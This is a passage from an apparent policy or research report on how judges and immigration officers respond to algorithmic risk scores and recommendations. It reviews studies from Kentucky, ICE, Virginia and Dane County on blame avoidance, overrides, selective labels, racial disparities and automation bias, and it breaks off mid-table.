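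Decision-makers are blamed mainly for releasing people because, as the practitioners in northern England observed, nobody can show that a detention was needless. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky judge who in 2018 set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, and nobody knows whether he would have come to court if he had been released.

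### The threshold for release

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if she releases him. Let *Cm* be the cost to her if he does, and *Cd* the cost to her of detaining him. *Cm* might include hostile headlines and lost votes, and *Cd* her discomfort at jailing someone whom no court has convicted. She releases him when

*p* × *Cm* < *Cd*,

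or in other words when *p* is below the threshold *p\** = *Cd* / *Cm*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Cd* is 2 and *Cm* is 10. The judge releases anyone whose risk she puts below 2/10, or 20%. If state policy recommends releasing this kind of defendant and he then commits a crime, she can say that she followed the policy. She would take less blame, so *Cm* falls to 8 and her threshold rises to 2/8, or 25%. If the policy recommends detention and she releases him anyway, her critics can show that she had a warning. She would take more blame, so *Cm* rises to 12.5 and her threshold falls to 2/12.5, or 16%.

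| Illustration | Cost of a bad release | Threshold | Defendant with an 18% risk | Defendant with a 22% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 10 | 20% | Release | Detain |
| Policy recommends release | 8 | 25% | Release | Release |
| Policy recommends detention | 12.5 | 16% | Detain | Detain |

The judge's view of each defendant is the same in all three rows. A recommendation changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk is near her threshold, so a defendant with a 5% risk is released in all three.

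*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) develops a model of this kind for bail. The judge chooses whether to require money for release. Some defendants pay, so the harsh choice doesn't always lead to jail, and its cost to the judge is *Cd* multiplied by the chance that the defendant stays in jail. If that chance were 50% in the illustration, the cost would halve, and the judge's threshold without a recommendation would be 10% instead of 20%. The simple formula is the special case in which the harsh choice always leads to jail.

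Albright also assumes that the judge worries only about damage to her reputation. Real judges presumably care about the defendant and the public too, but the argument works as long as reputation is one of their concerns. She gives anecdotes of officials both deflecting blame and attracting it. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The probation officer who expected to be asked why he had overruled a score was worried about this second kind of blame.

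### Kentucky's judges get a recommendation

Kentucky is a good place to test the theory because its judges had scores before they had recommendations. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used a single points-based tool with 12 questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer called the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

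From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override a recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so if a recommendation matters only for the information it conveys, the law should not have changed their decisions. If it matters because it shifts blame, judges should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk ones as before.

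Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 cases, using two methods. The first, called differences-in-differences, compares the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk group than in the high-risk group, from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. It rose at every score from 0 to 13. But judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

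The second method uses only cases near the cut-off. Defendants who scored 13 got the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, although their predicted risks were nearly the same. After the law took effect, judges gave lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because defendants just below the cut-off were labelled "moderate" instead of "high" and fewer of them had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an increase of 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% on a base of 16%.

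Both estimates may be too high. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had not considered it before. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared defendants on either side of the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases.

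After allowing for the other 20%, she estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. This estimate applies only to cases near the high-risk cut-off, so it does not correct the 50% figure, which covers all low-risk and moderate-risk cases and is still an upper bound.

The 80% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It relies on less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, Albright's formula would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

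Her other check is more persuasive. She looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero, which means they had no convictions, pending cases or missed hearings. A judge can easily see without a label that such a person is low risk, so adding the label should make little difference. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 points in these cases, from 66%.

### What else could explain the Kentucky result

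Albright concludes that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Her results are hard to explain if recommendations only give judges information, but she did not measure blame, and other motives would have produced the same pattern. Judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. Some may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving a reason, although saying "flight risk" takes little effort.

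The recommendation might also have changed judges' estimates of risk. A judge can't learn from a label such as "moderate" how many defendants with that label miss court or commit a crime. She might have inferred from the recommendation that fewer do than she had thought. This seems less likely for people with a score of zero, whom judges already considered safe.

The law ran to about 150 pages and made other changes too. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out of her sample.

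Risk assessment had much less effect in a large Texas county that introduced it overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that release on bonds requiring no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. The two places differ in too many ways to say whether Kentucky's explicit recommendation explains the contrast.

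### A tool that stopped recommending release

US immigration authorities made the opposite change. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Their software rates each person's risk of flight and danger to the public and makes a recommendation. The officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The software could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release option.

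Because the change was sudden, Hausman (2025) could estimate its effect in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. He found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

Before the change, Hausman reports, officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers could have kept releasing people by overriding it more often, but their rate of disagreement rose only slightly. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

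The threshold model would predict this for an officer who is no longer protected from blame by one recommendation and now faces the opposite one. The lopsided overrides also fit the model, since only a release can lead to a visible mistake.

When ICE removed the recommendation, it also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so Hausman cannot isolate the effect of the removal. ICE officers are also less independent than judges, and they may have followed the software because they took it as an instruction from their managers.

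The politics of immigration were changing too. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found that officers in ICE's New York office began rejecting recommendations to release in February 2017, just after President Trump took office. The software change four months later may have partly formalised what some officers were already doing. But a gradual change in attitudes would not easily explain a sudden drop on 5 June.

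Officers who release people against the tool's advice can also face an audit. HSToday describes one by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found the written justification inadequate in 71% of them. They may well have been right about the paperwork, but an officer can stay out of such a sample by detaining everyone the tool recommends detaining.

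### Judges before an election

Judges who face re-election have more to lose from a bad release than judges who don't, and the election date is known in advance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used this to study bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Their data cover 38,953 hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. These judges were much more willing than ICE officers to disagree with a tool, and released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining.

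Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The algorithm's accuracy does not explain why judges would trust it more for those few months, so the result is good evidence that public scrutiny affects how judges respond to risk.

It is weaker evidence that the *recommendation* affects them. Suppose an election made any bad release twice as damaging to the judge, whatever the tool had recommended. In the illustration without a recommendation, her threshold would fall from 20% to 10%. She would detain the defendant with an 18% risk and still release the one with a 5% risk. Because the tool recommends detention for people with high scores, she would appear to be following it more closely even if she had never looked at it.

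Angelova and colleagues also found little change in how often defendants missed court or were rearrested, and concluded that public scrutiny of this kind doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But only 17 judges were on the ballot, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

### When a recommendation makes decisions worse

A reviewer might also dislike departing from a recommendation even when nobody is checking. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss if she goes against a recommendation and is wrong. The loss may come from an audit or a public backlash, but it may also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can become the point from which they measure both. A doctor who misses a disease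 might feel worse about it if an algorithm had told her to order the test.

Their threshold differs slightly from the one above because detention has a cost only if the person would have behaved well. The judge therefore compares *p* × *Cm* with (1 − *p*) × *Cd*, which gives a threshold of *Cd* / (*Cd* + *Cm*). With *Cd* = 2 and *Cm* = 10, the threshold is about 17%. If a recommendation to detain adds 2.5 to the cost of a bad release, the threshold falls to about 14%.

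In Albright's theory, a recommendation to release reduces the blame a judge faces if the release turns out badly, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's it can increase the blame for detaining someone who would have behaved well. Both effects make release more likely, but Albright's account seems more realistic for bail, where nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that the extra loss leads people to follow recommendations too closely and make too little use of their private information. Suppose the judge is right that the defendant's risk is 18%, because of something she learned at the hearing. Without the extra loss, releasing him has an expected loss of 1.8 and detaining him has a loss of 2, so she should release him, but a recommendation to detain leads her to detain him. If the recommendations are little better than guesses, the harm from cases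 like this can exceed the value of the information the recommendations provide, and she would decide better without them. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such situations can exist, but we can't tell from a theoretical model how common they are in courts or clinics.

They suggest two remedies. If reviewers are too reluctant to depart from recommendations to detain, the designer can have the tool recommend detention less often. The tool can also return "don't know" in borderline cases, where the reviewer's own information is most useful, so that she goes back to her ordinary threshold.

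Removing the recommendation and leaving only the score may not be enough. The reviewer is then free in principle to set her own threshold for detention, rather than follow one built into a recommendation, but she may still read a high score as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that withholding some scores can help in that case, although it also discards information.

Whether following a recommendation too closely does harm also depends on the threshold the reviewer would use without one. McLaughlin and Spiess mostly assume that, without a recommendation, she weighs the harms of each decision as society does. But judges who fear visible mistakes may already detain too many people. Suppose, in the first illustration, that the harm of detention to society is 2.5 but the judge counts only 2. The right threshold is then 25%, and the protection from blame that a recommendation to release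 gives her raises her threshold from 20% to 25%. If 20% had been right, the same protection would lead her to release too many people.

### Whoever sets the recommendation makes policy

Kentucky's legislature chose to recommend lenient bail for risk scores below 14. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in only 32% of cases, although 90% were low or moderate risk. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match judges' existing decisions would have covered only scores below 4. The tool's predictions were compatible with either cut-off. By choosing the higher one, the legislature decided that Kentucky should jail fewer people before trial.

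ICE made a decision of the same kind through its software. In February 2015, under President Obama, the tool stopped recommending release on bond, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release at all. The department later said it made the second change to align the tool with a presidential order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) argue that political preferences drove the tool's recommendations, even though ICE presented them as assessments of flight risk and danger.

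Kentucky's legislators put their recommendation in a statute, where voters could read it and object. ICE's algorithm was not public until Evans and Koulish obtained it and described how it worked. Hausman suggests that agencies should change an algorithm as openly as they change any other policy.

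## When judges depart from the score

Under supplementary use, a reviewer can override the recommendation, whoever writes it. Supporters of risk tools usually call this power a safeguard, because a judge may notice something about a defendant that no formula includes. But a judge may also replace a good prediction with a bad one, so the power is worth having only if overrides do more good than harm.

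### How good an override has to be

A judge who overrides a tool's yes-or-no predictions gets more answers right than the tool only if more than half of her overrides correct an error. Suppose the tool predicts correctly for 900 of 1,000 defendants, and she overrides 100 of its predictions. If she picks the 100 at random, about 90 of her overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one and about 10 will do the reverse, which leaves about 900 − 90 + 10 = 820 right answers. If half of her overrides correct an error, the total stays at 900. In general, if she makes *n* overrides and a share *q* of them correct an error, the number of right answers changes by *n* × (2*q* − 1).

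This standard is hard to meet when the tool is accurate. Only one in ten of this tool's predictions is wrong, and the judge needs to find a group of cases in which more than half are wrong. A weaker tool makes more errors for her to find, and the tools that courts use are much weaker than this one. But she could not have foreseen many of those errors. If a defendant with a 20% risk goes on to commit a crime, the prediction that he wouldn't was wrong, but it may still have been the best anyone could have made.

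The figure of one half also assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that a bad release does 10 units of harm and a needless detention does 2, as in the earlier illustration of blame. If the judge detains five people whom the tool would have released, and only one of them would have committed a crime, she prevents 10 units of harm and causes 8. She has reduced the total harm even though four of her five overrides were mistakes. To justify releasing people whom the tool would have detained, she would have to be right more than five times in six. People who weigh crime and detention differently can therefore disagree about whether the same overrides helped.

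### Why it is hard to tell

Researchers can't count how many overrides were right, because they only see how defendants behave if a judge releases them. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge detains ten of them. Of the 90 she releases, nine miss court or commit a crime, a rate of 10%. If she had followed the tool, the rate would have been between 9% and 19%, depending on what the other ten did, so she may have done slightly worse than the tool or much better.

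We can't assume that the ten would have behaved like the 90, since she presumably had some reason to treat them differently. Working out the best and worst cases doesn't help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried this with bail decisions in a large American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges might have done worse than the tool.

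Judges may also care about more than risk, a difficulty economists call the problem of omitted payoffs. A judge might give a 19-year-old a short sentence because she considers him less to blame than an older man, even though she expects him to reoffend. A researcher who counts only reoffending would record her decision as a bad prediction.

Both problems affect how we should read an influential simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). It suggested that if an algorithm decided who stayed in jail before trial, crime could fall by up to 24% with no increase in the jail population, and racial disparities could fall too. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, object that such work may overestimate how often judges make prediction errors, because some apparent errors are deliberate leniency. They also point out that most such research imagines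 the algorithm replacing the judge, whereas in practice judges receive the score and still make the decision.

### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Angelova and colleagues worked around selective labels by using differences in how many people judges release. About 60 judges rotate through the city's bail court, which is open around the clock, so defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Over many cases, judges on the same kinds of shift see similar defendants.

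If one judge released every defendant whose score fell below some cut-off, the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among them would measure the risk of everyone below that cut-off, including other judges' defendants. Where no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fitted a line, and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct there would be at each possible release rate if the tool alone decided.

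They could then compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

For example, they estimate that 13.8% of the defendants the tool recommends releasing, about 84.5% of all defendants, would commit misconduct. If a hypothetical judge released the same share of defendants and 17% of them committed misconduct, the judge would do 3.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

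Holding the release rate fixed separates a judge's predictions from her leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the policy does could override it every day and still have a difference of zero, as long as she released people in order of their scores.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool adds up points, much as the PSA does, and recommends detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

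On average, these overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the tool choose the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

The comparison with the tool is much more certain than the comparison with chance. The share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed close to 90% when the researchers changed how they fitted the lines, and rose to 95% when they replaced the city's tool with a more sophisticated machine learning model. The 69% from the comparison with chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. It also depends on an estimate, with a standard error of one point, that 14.7%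 of *all* defendants would commit misconduct if released. That is only 1.2 points below the 15.9% rate among defendants whom judges actually released.

Omitted payoffs are less of a problem here than they would be at sentencing, because the law requires the city's bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But judges might still have other aims. A judge who deliberately favoured young defendants, for example, would look like a poor predictor overall but might predict well among the young. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. The results were similar when they counted only new violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This doesn't rule out leniency for reasons missing from the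 data, such as a defendant's children, but it makes hidden aims an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

### What the better judges did differently

About six of the 62 judges (10%) beat the tool, which suggests that a person with a tool can do better than the tool alone. But the estimate is uncertain, and the true number could be anywhere from none to about 14. There is stronger evidence that some judges are consistently better than others. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

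The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the six, so Angelova and colleagues called judges "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and called the rest "high-skill". A judge with an 85% probability of doing worse would count as high-skill, so that group probably includes some judges who did not beat the tool.

The high-skill and low-skill judges used the recorded facts (*X* in this report's notation) in almost the same way. They overrode the tool equally often, at the same points on the scale, and for defendants with similar records. To see what else the judges were using, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. When the high-skill judges departed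 from their usual response to the recorded facts, they brought in useful private information (*U*), while the low-skill judges brought in mostly noise (*e*).

Much of this private information was in a written report, which included details the tool ignored. The judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, where the defendant appeared by video for less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than their colleagues to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although these facts did predict misconduct.

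Judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually after a different judge had released him. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants they saw, while high-skill judges barely changed. Across all judges, misconduct among the people they released did not measurably fall, so the harsher decisions were no more accurate.

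High-skill and low-skill judges also set different conditions. Low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money bail. High-skill judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions related to drugs and alcohol, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance use and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

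This complicates the claim that the better judges were better at prediction. If treatment or supervision stops some people from missing court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate than one who doesn't, even if both release the same people. That would still be a good reason to let her depart from a recommendation, but it would show that she manages risk well, not that she assesses it more accurately than the tool.

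Research outside the courts is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In another, most departures by doctors from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But a third study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't suit the patient.

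### Virginia: leniency towards the young

Judges have more room for other aims when they sentence people. Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. The state had lengthened sentences for violent offenders in 1994, and it wanted to free up prison beds by diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts statewide used a points-based tool for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. The tool predicted whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years. If someone scored among the lowest-risk quarter, the judge saw a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment.

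The recommendation affected sentences. People who scored just low enough to get it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations to divert someone. The tool did not recommend harsher sentences for high scorers, who faced the ordinary sentencing guidelines. Judges departed from those guidelines in about 20% of all felony cases, split evenly between harsher and more lenient sentences.

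Stevenson and Doleac detected little benefit from risk assessment in Virginia. Sentences became shorter for offenders with low scores and longer for those with high scores, so the overall use of incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they didn't find them very helpful. In the Texas county, the effect of risk assessment faded too, and much faster.

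Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to how judges treated young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises a person's score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences rose by 12%, both relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, these relative increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

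The judges could defend departing from the score for young defendants by saying that the tool was never meant to decide how much a 20-year-old deserves to be punished. Where sentencing law allows judges to consider culpability, I think this defence is stronger than the objection, from a critic who counts only crimes, that they threw away much of the tool's value. But youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, and courts that will not act on it should expect less from a risk tool than its accuracy figures suggest.

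But leniency towards the young may not explain the whole result. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool and found that, even under ideal conditions, its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Both their tool and Virginia's could still sort many defendants by risk, but perhaps judges could already do much of that sorting without help. Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that prison was making high-risk people more likely to reoffend, an effect that could have cancelled out the benefits.

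Attributing the leniency only to judges is also a simplification. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors see the scores while they negotiate, so some of the leniency must have come from prosecutors.

Average sentences for people convicted of sex offences fell after a separate tool for them was introduced, even though it could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. People who scored just above a cut-off did get longer sentences than those just below it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, much as a recommendation may have done in Kentucky. They did not test this directly, but many of the judges they interviewed described the same one-sided blame for bad releases.

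### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Virginia introduced its tool everywhere at once, so researchers had to infer its effects by comparing different kinds of defendant. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers believe was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. In the trial, held in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible arrest. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the record they were based on. Otherwise the judge decided without it. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

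Two analyses use interim data from 1,891 cases in the trial. The researchers knew the PSA's recommendation even when the judge did not, so they could see how often judges agreed with it when they had not been shown it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the following.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
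|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in about three-quarters of cases after seeing its recommendation, but would have agreed in about 70% without seeing it. Seeing the recommendation added less than 6 points, so the right-hand column alone overstates the PSA's influence. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge set a signature bond instead in 48% of cases, but the judge overrode only 11% of recommendations for a signature bond. The rates were similar in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges overrode 54% and 12% respectively. Immigration officers, by contrast, almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

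Random assignment also helps with selective labels. Suppose each half of the trial contains the same unknown number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 560 of them with the PSA and 550 without it. Whatever the total is, the judge imposed needless cash bail on ten fewer people with the PSA. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in mistakes between the two halves without knowing how many the judge made in either.

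That difference was close to zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the PSA did not significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. An overall average could hide these opposite effects.

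Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had decided every case. There would have been more needless cash bail than under the judge and, for new violent crime, more mistakes overall. In Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 judges, the tool usually did better than the people overriding it, but that study compared judges and the tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, the PSA's policy recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, so the recommendations would have produced more needless bail even if the scores ranked people exactly as well as the judge did. The Dane County result is a good reason not to follow that county's recommendations automatically. It is much weaker evidence that the judge was better at predicting risk, because a more lenient policy based on the same scores might have done as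 well.

Both analyses report interim results, based on about 40% of the cases enrolled. They may also cover very few judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the PSA, but elsewhere they refer to judges in the plural. If one judge made most of the decisions, the trial shows how that judge used the PSA, and another might have used it quite differently.

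Before the full results were available, the county announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Lawful aims and race

The best defence of overrides is that a decision can be right even if it makes the prediction worse. Virginia's leniency towards young people is a good example, because judges can state the reason openly and the law has long recognised it. But judges who pursue a lawful aim should do so for everyone it applies to, and the evidence on race suggests that they don't always.

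Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities in Virginia as a whole. But in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence, sentences for black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. Some of that gap in leniency might reflect relevant facts the researchers couldn't see, but a general belief that young people deserve mercy, or that prison should be a last resort, would not explain it.

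In the city with 62 judges, the overreaction to other people's crimes also differed by the defendant's race. After a judge heard about a serious violent crime by someone on release, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. It is hard to think of a lawful aim that would justify this difference.

This doesn't mean judges should always follow the tool. Among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of the judges in that city produced smaller disparities between white and non-white defendants than the tool would have, and the more accurate judges tended to be in this group. In Dane County, following the PSA automatically would have led to more needless cash bail, particularly for non-white arrestees. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that full compliance might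 have slightly increased racial disparities in Virginia too, though that result is not robust.

### Who should be allowed to override?

A court that wanted to restrict discretion only for the judges who use it badly would struggle to identify them. In the study of 62 judges, experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear pattern among the judges' backgrounds, and it is a poor basis for deciding who may override the tool. How often a judge overrode the tool didn't predict performance either, so a court that audited only the judges with the most overrides would miss many of those who perform poorly.

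Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which private information is useful, and giving them regular feedback about defendants they released who then committed misconduct. The teaching seems promising, at least where the useful information is as concrete as a defendant's ability to pay bail. The feedback needs some care, because a judge who hears only about her bad releases may learn to detain more people.

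## How reviewers come to rely too much on a score

A reviewer relies too much on a tool when she accepts its output even though other information available to her shows that it is wrong. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A judge who overrides a good prediction for a bad reason makes the opposite mistake.

### Errors of commission and omission

Suppose a clerk copies another man's violent conviction into a defendant's PSA report. The court file shows the mistake, but the judge looks only at the scores and sets bail to match them. The judge has made an error of commission, acting on a wrong output.

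Reviewers make an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. Suppose a clinic's software flags patients at high risk of suicide. A patient who wasn't flagged mentions that he has been giving away his belongings. The clinician would normally ask why, but she moves on because the software didn't flag him.

Much of the early research was on pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which pilots in a simulated engine fire had an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. Pilots can also make errors of omission, such as failing to notice that the plane is drifting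 from its planned altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

In all these cases the person could have known better. If no record available to the judge had shown the clerk's mistake, her decision would have been wrong but not biased.

### How a score changes the review

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave on bail, and showed some of them a risk score. Of the 156 people who described how they had used the score, 79 started from it and adjusted, while 58 formed their own view first. On average, seeing the score closed 61% of the gap between the predictions people made without it and the score itself.

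A score can also lead people to check less. Skitka and colleagues (2000) argued that automation bias comes mainly from the habit of saving mental effort, because accepting an output is easier than gathering and comparing the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. The students made errors of commission partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

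Other researchers put more weight on trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) trace automation bias to users who trust a system more than its reliability warrants, and Goddard and colleagues (2012) also treat excessive trust as a main cause in their review. Skitka's group found that people who believed computers were superior made more errors of commission, but the link was weak. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Making the file easier to search should help a reviewer who relies on the score to save effort, but it may do little for one who has read the file and still believes the computer.

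Workload and time pressure can make either problem worse, although people also make these errors when they have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which an employer leaves no reasonable time for checking. This seems right, because if an officer has two minutes per file, the problem is staffing, and training in critical thinking won't solve it.

A tool can also make reviewers feel less responsible for a decision because the automation seems to be in charge, an effect that Green and Chen, citing earlier work, call a "moral buffer". Reviewers affected this way may not notice that they have stopped making the decision themselves, unlike officers who knowingly follow a score they doubt to protect themselves from blame.

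Parasuraman and Manzey find that bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. Even without a recommendation, a score may change what the reviewer cares about. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that better predictions may not produce better decisions if a score makes officials focus on reducing risk at the expense of other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a conference talk on experiments with Green, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw risk scores. A judge affected in this way might predict more accurately but give too little weight to a defendant's liberty.

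### Telling bias from sensible reliance

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with a tool may be using it well, since a good tool is usually right. To find out, we need to compare how often she follows it when it is right and when it is wrong. In this invented example, three reviewers decide the same 200 yes-or-no cases with the same tool.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
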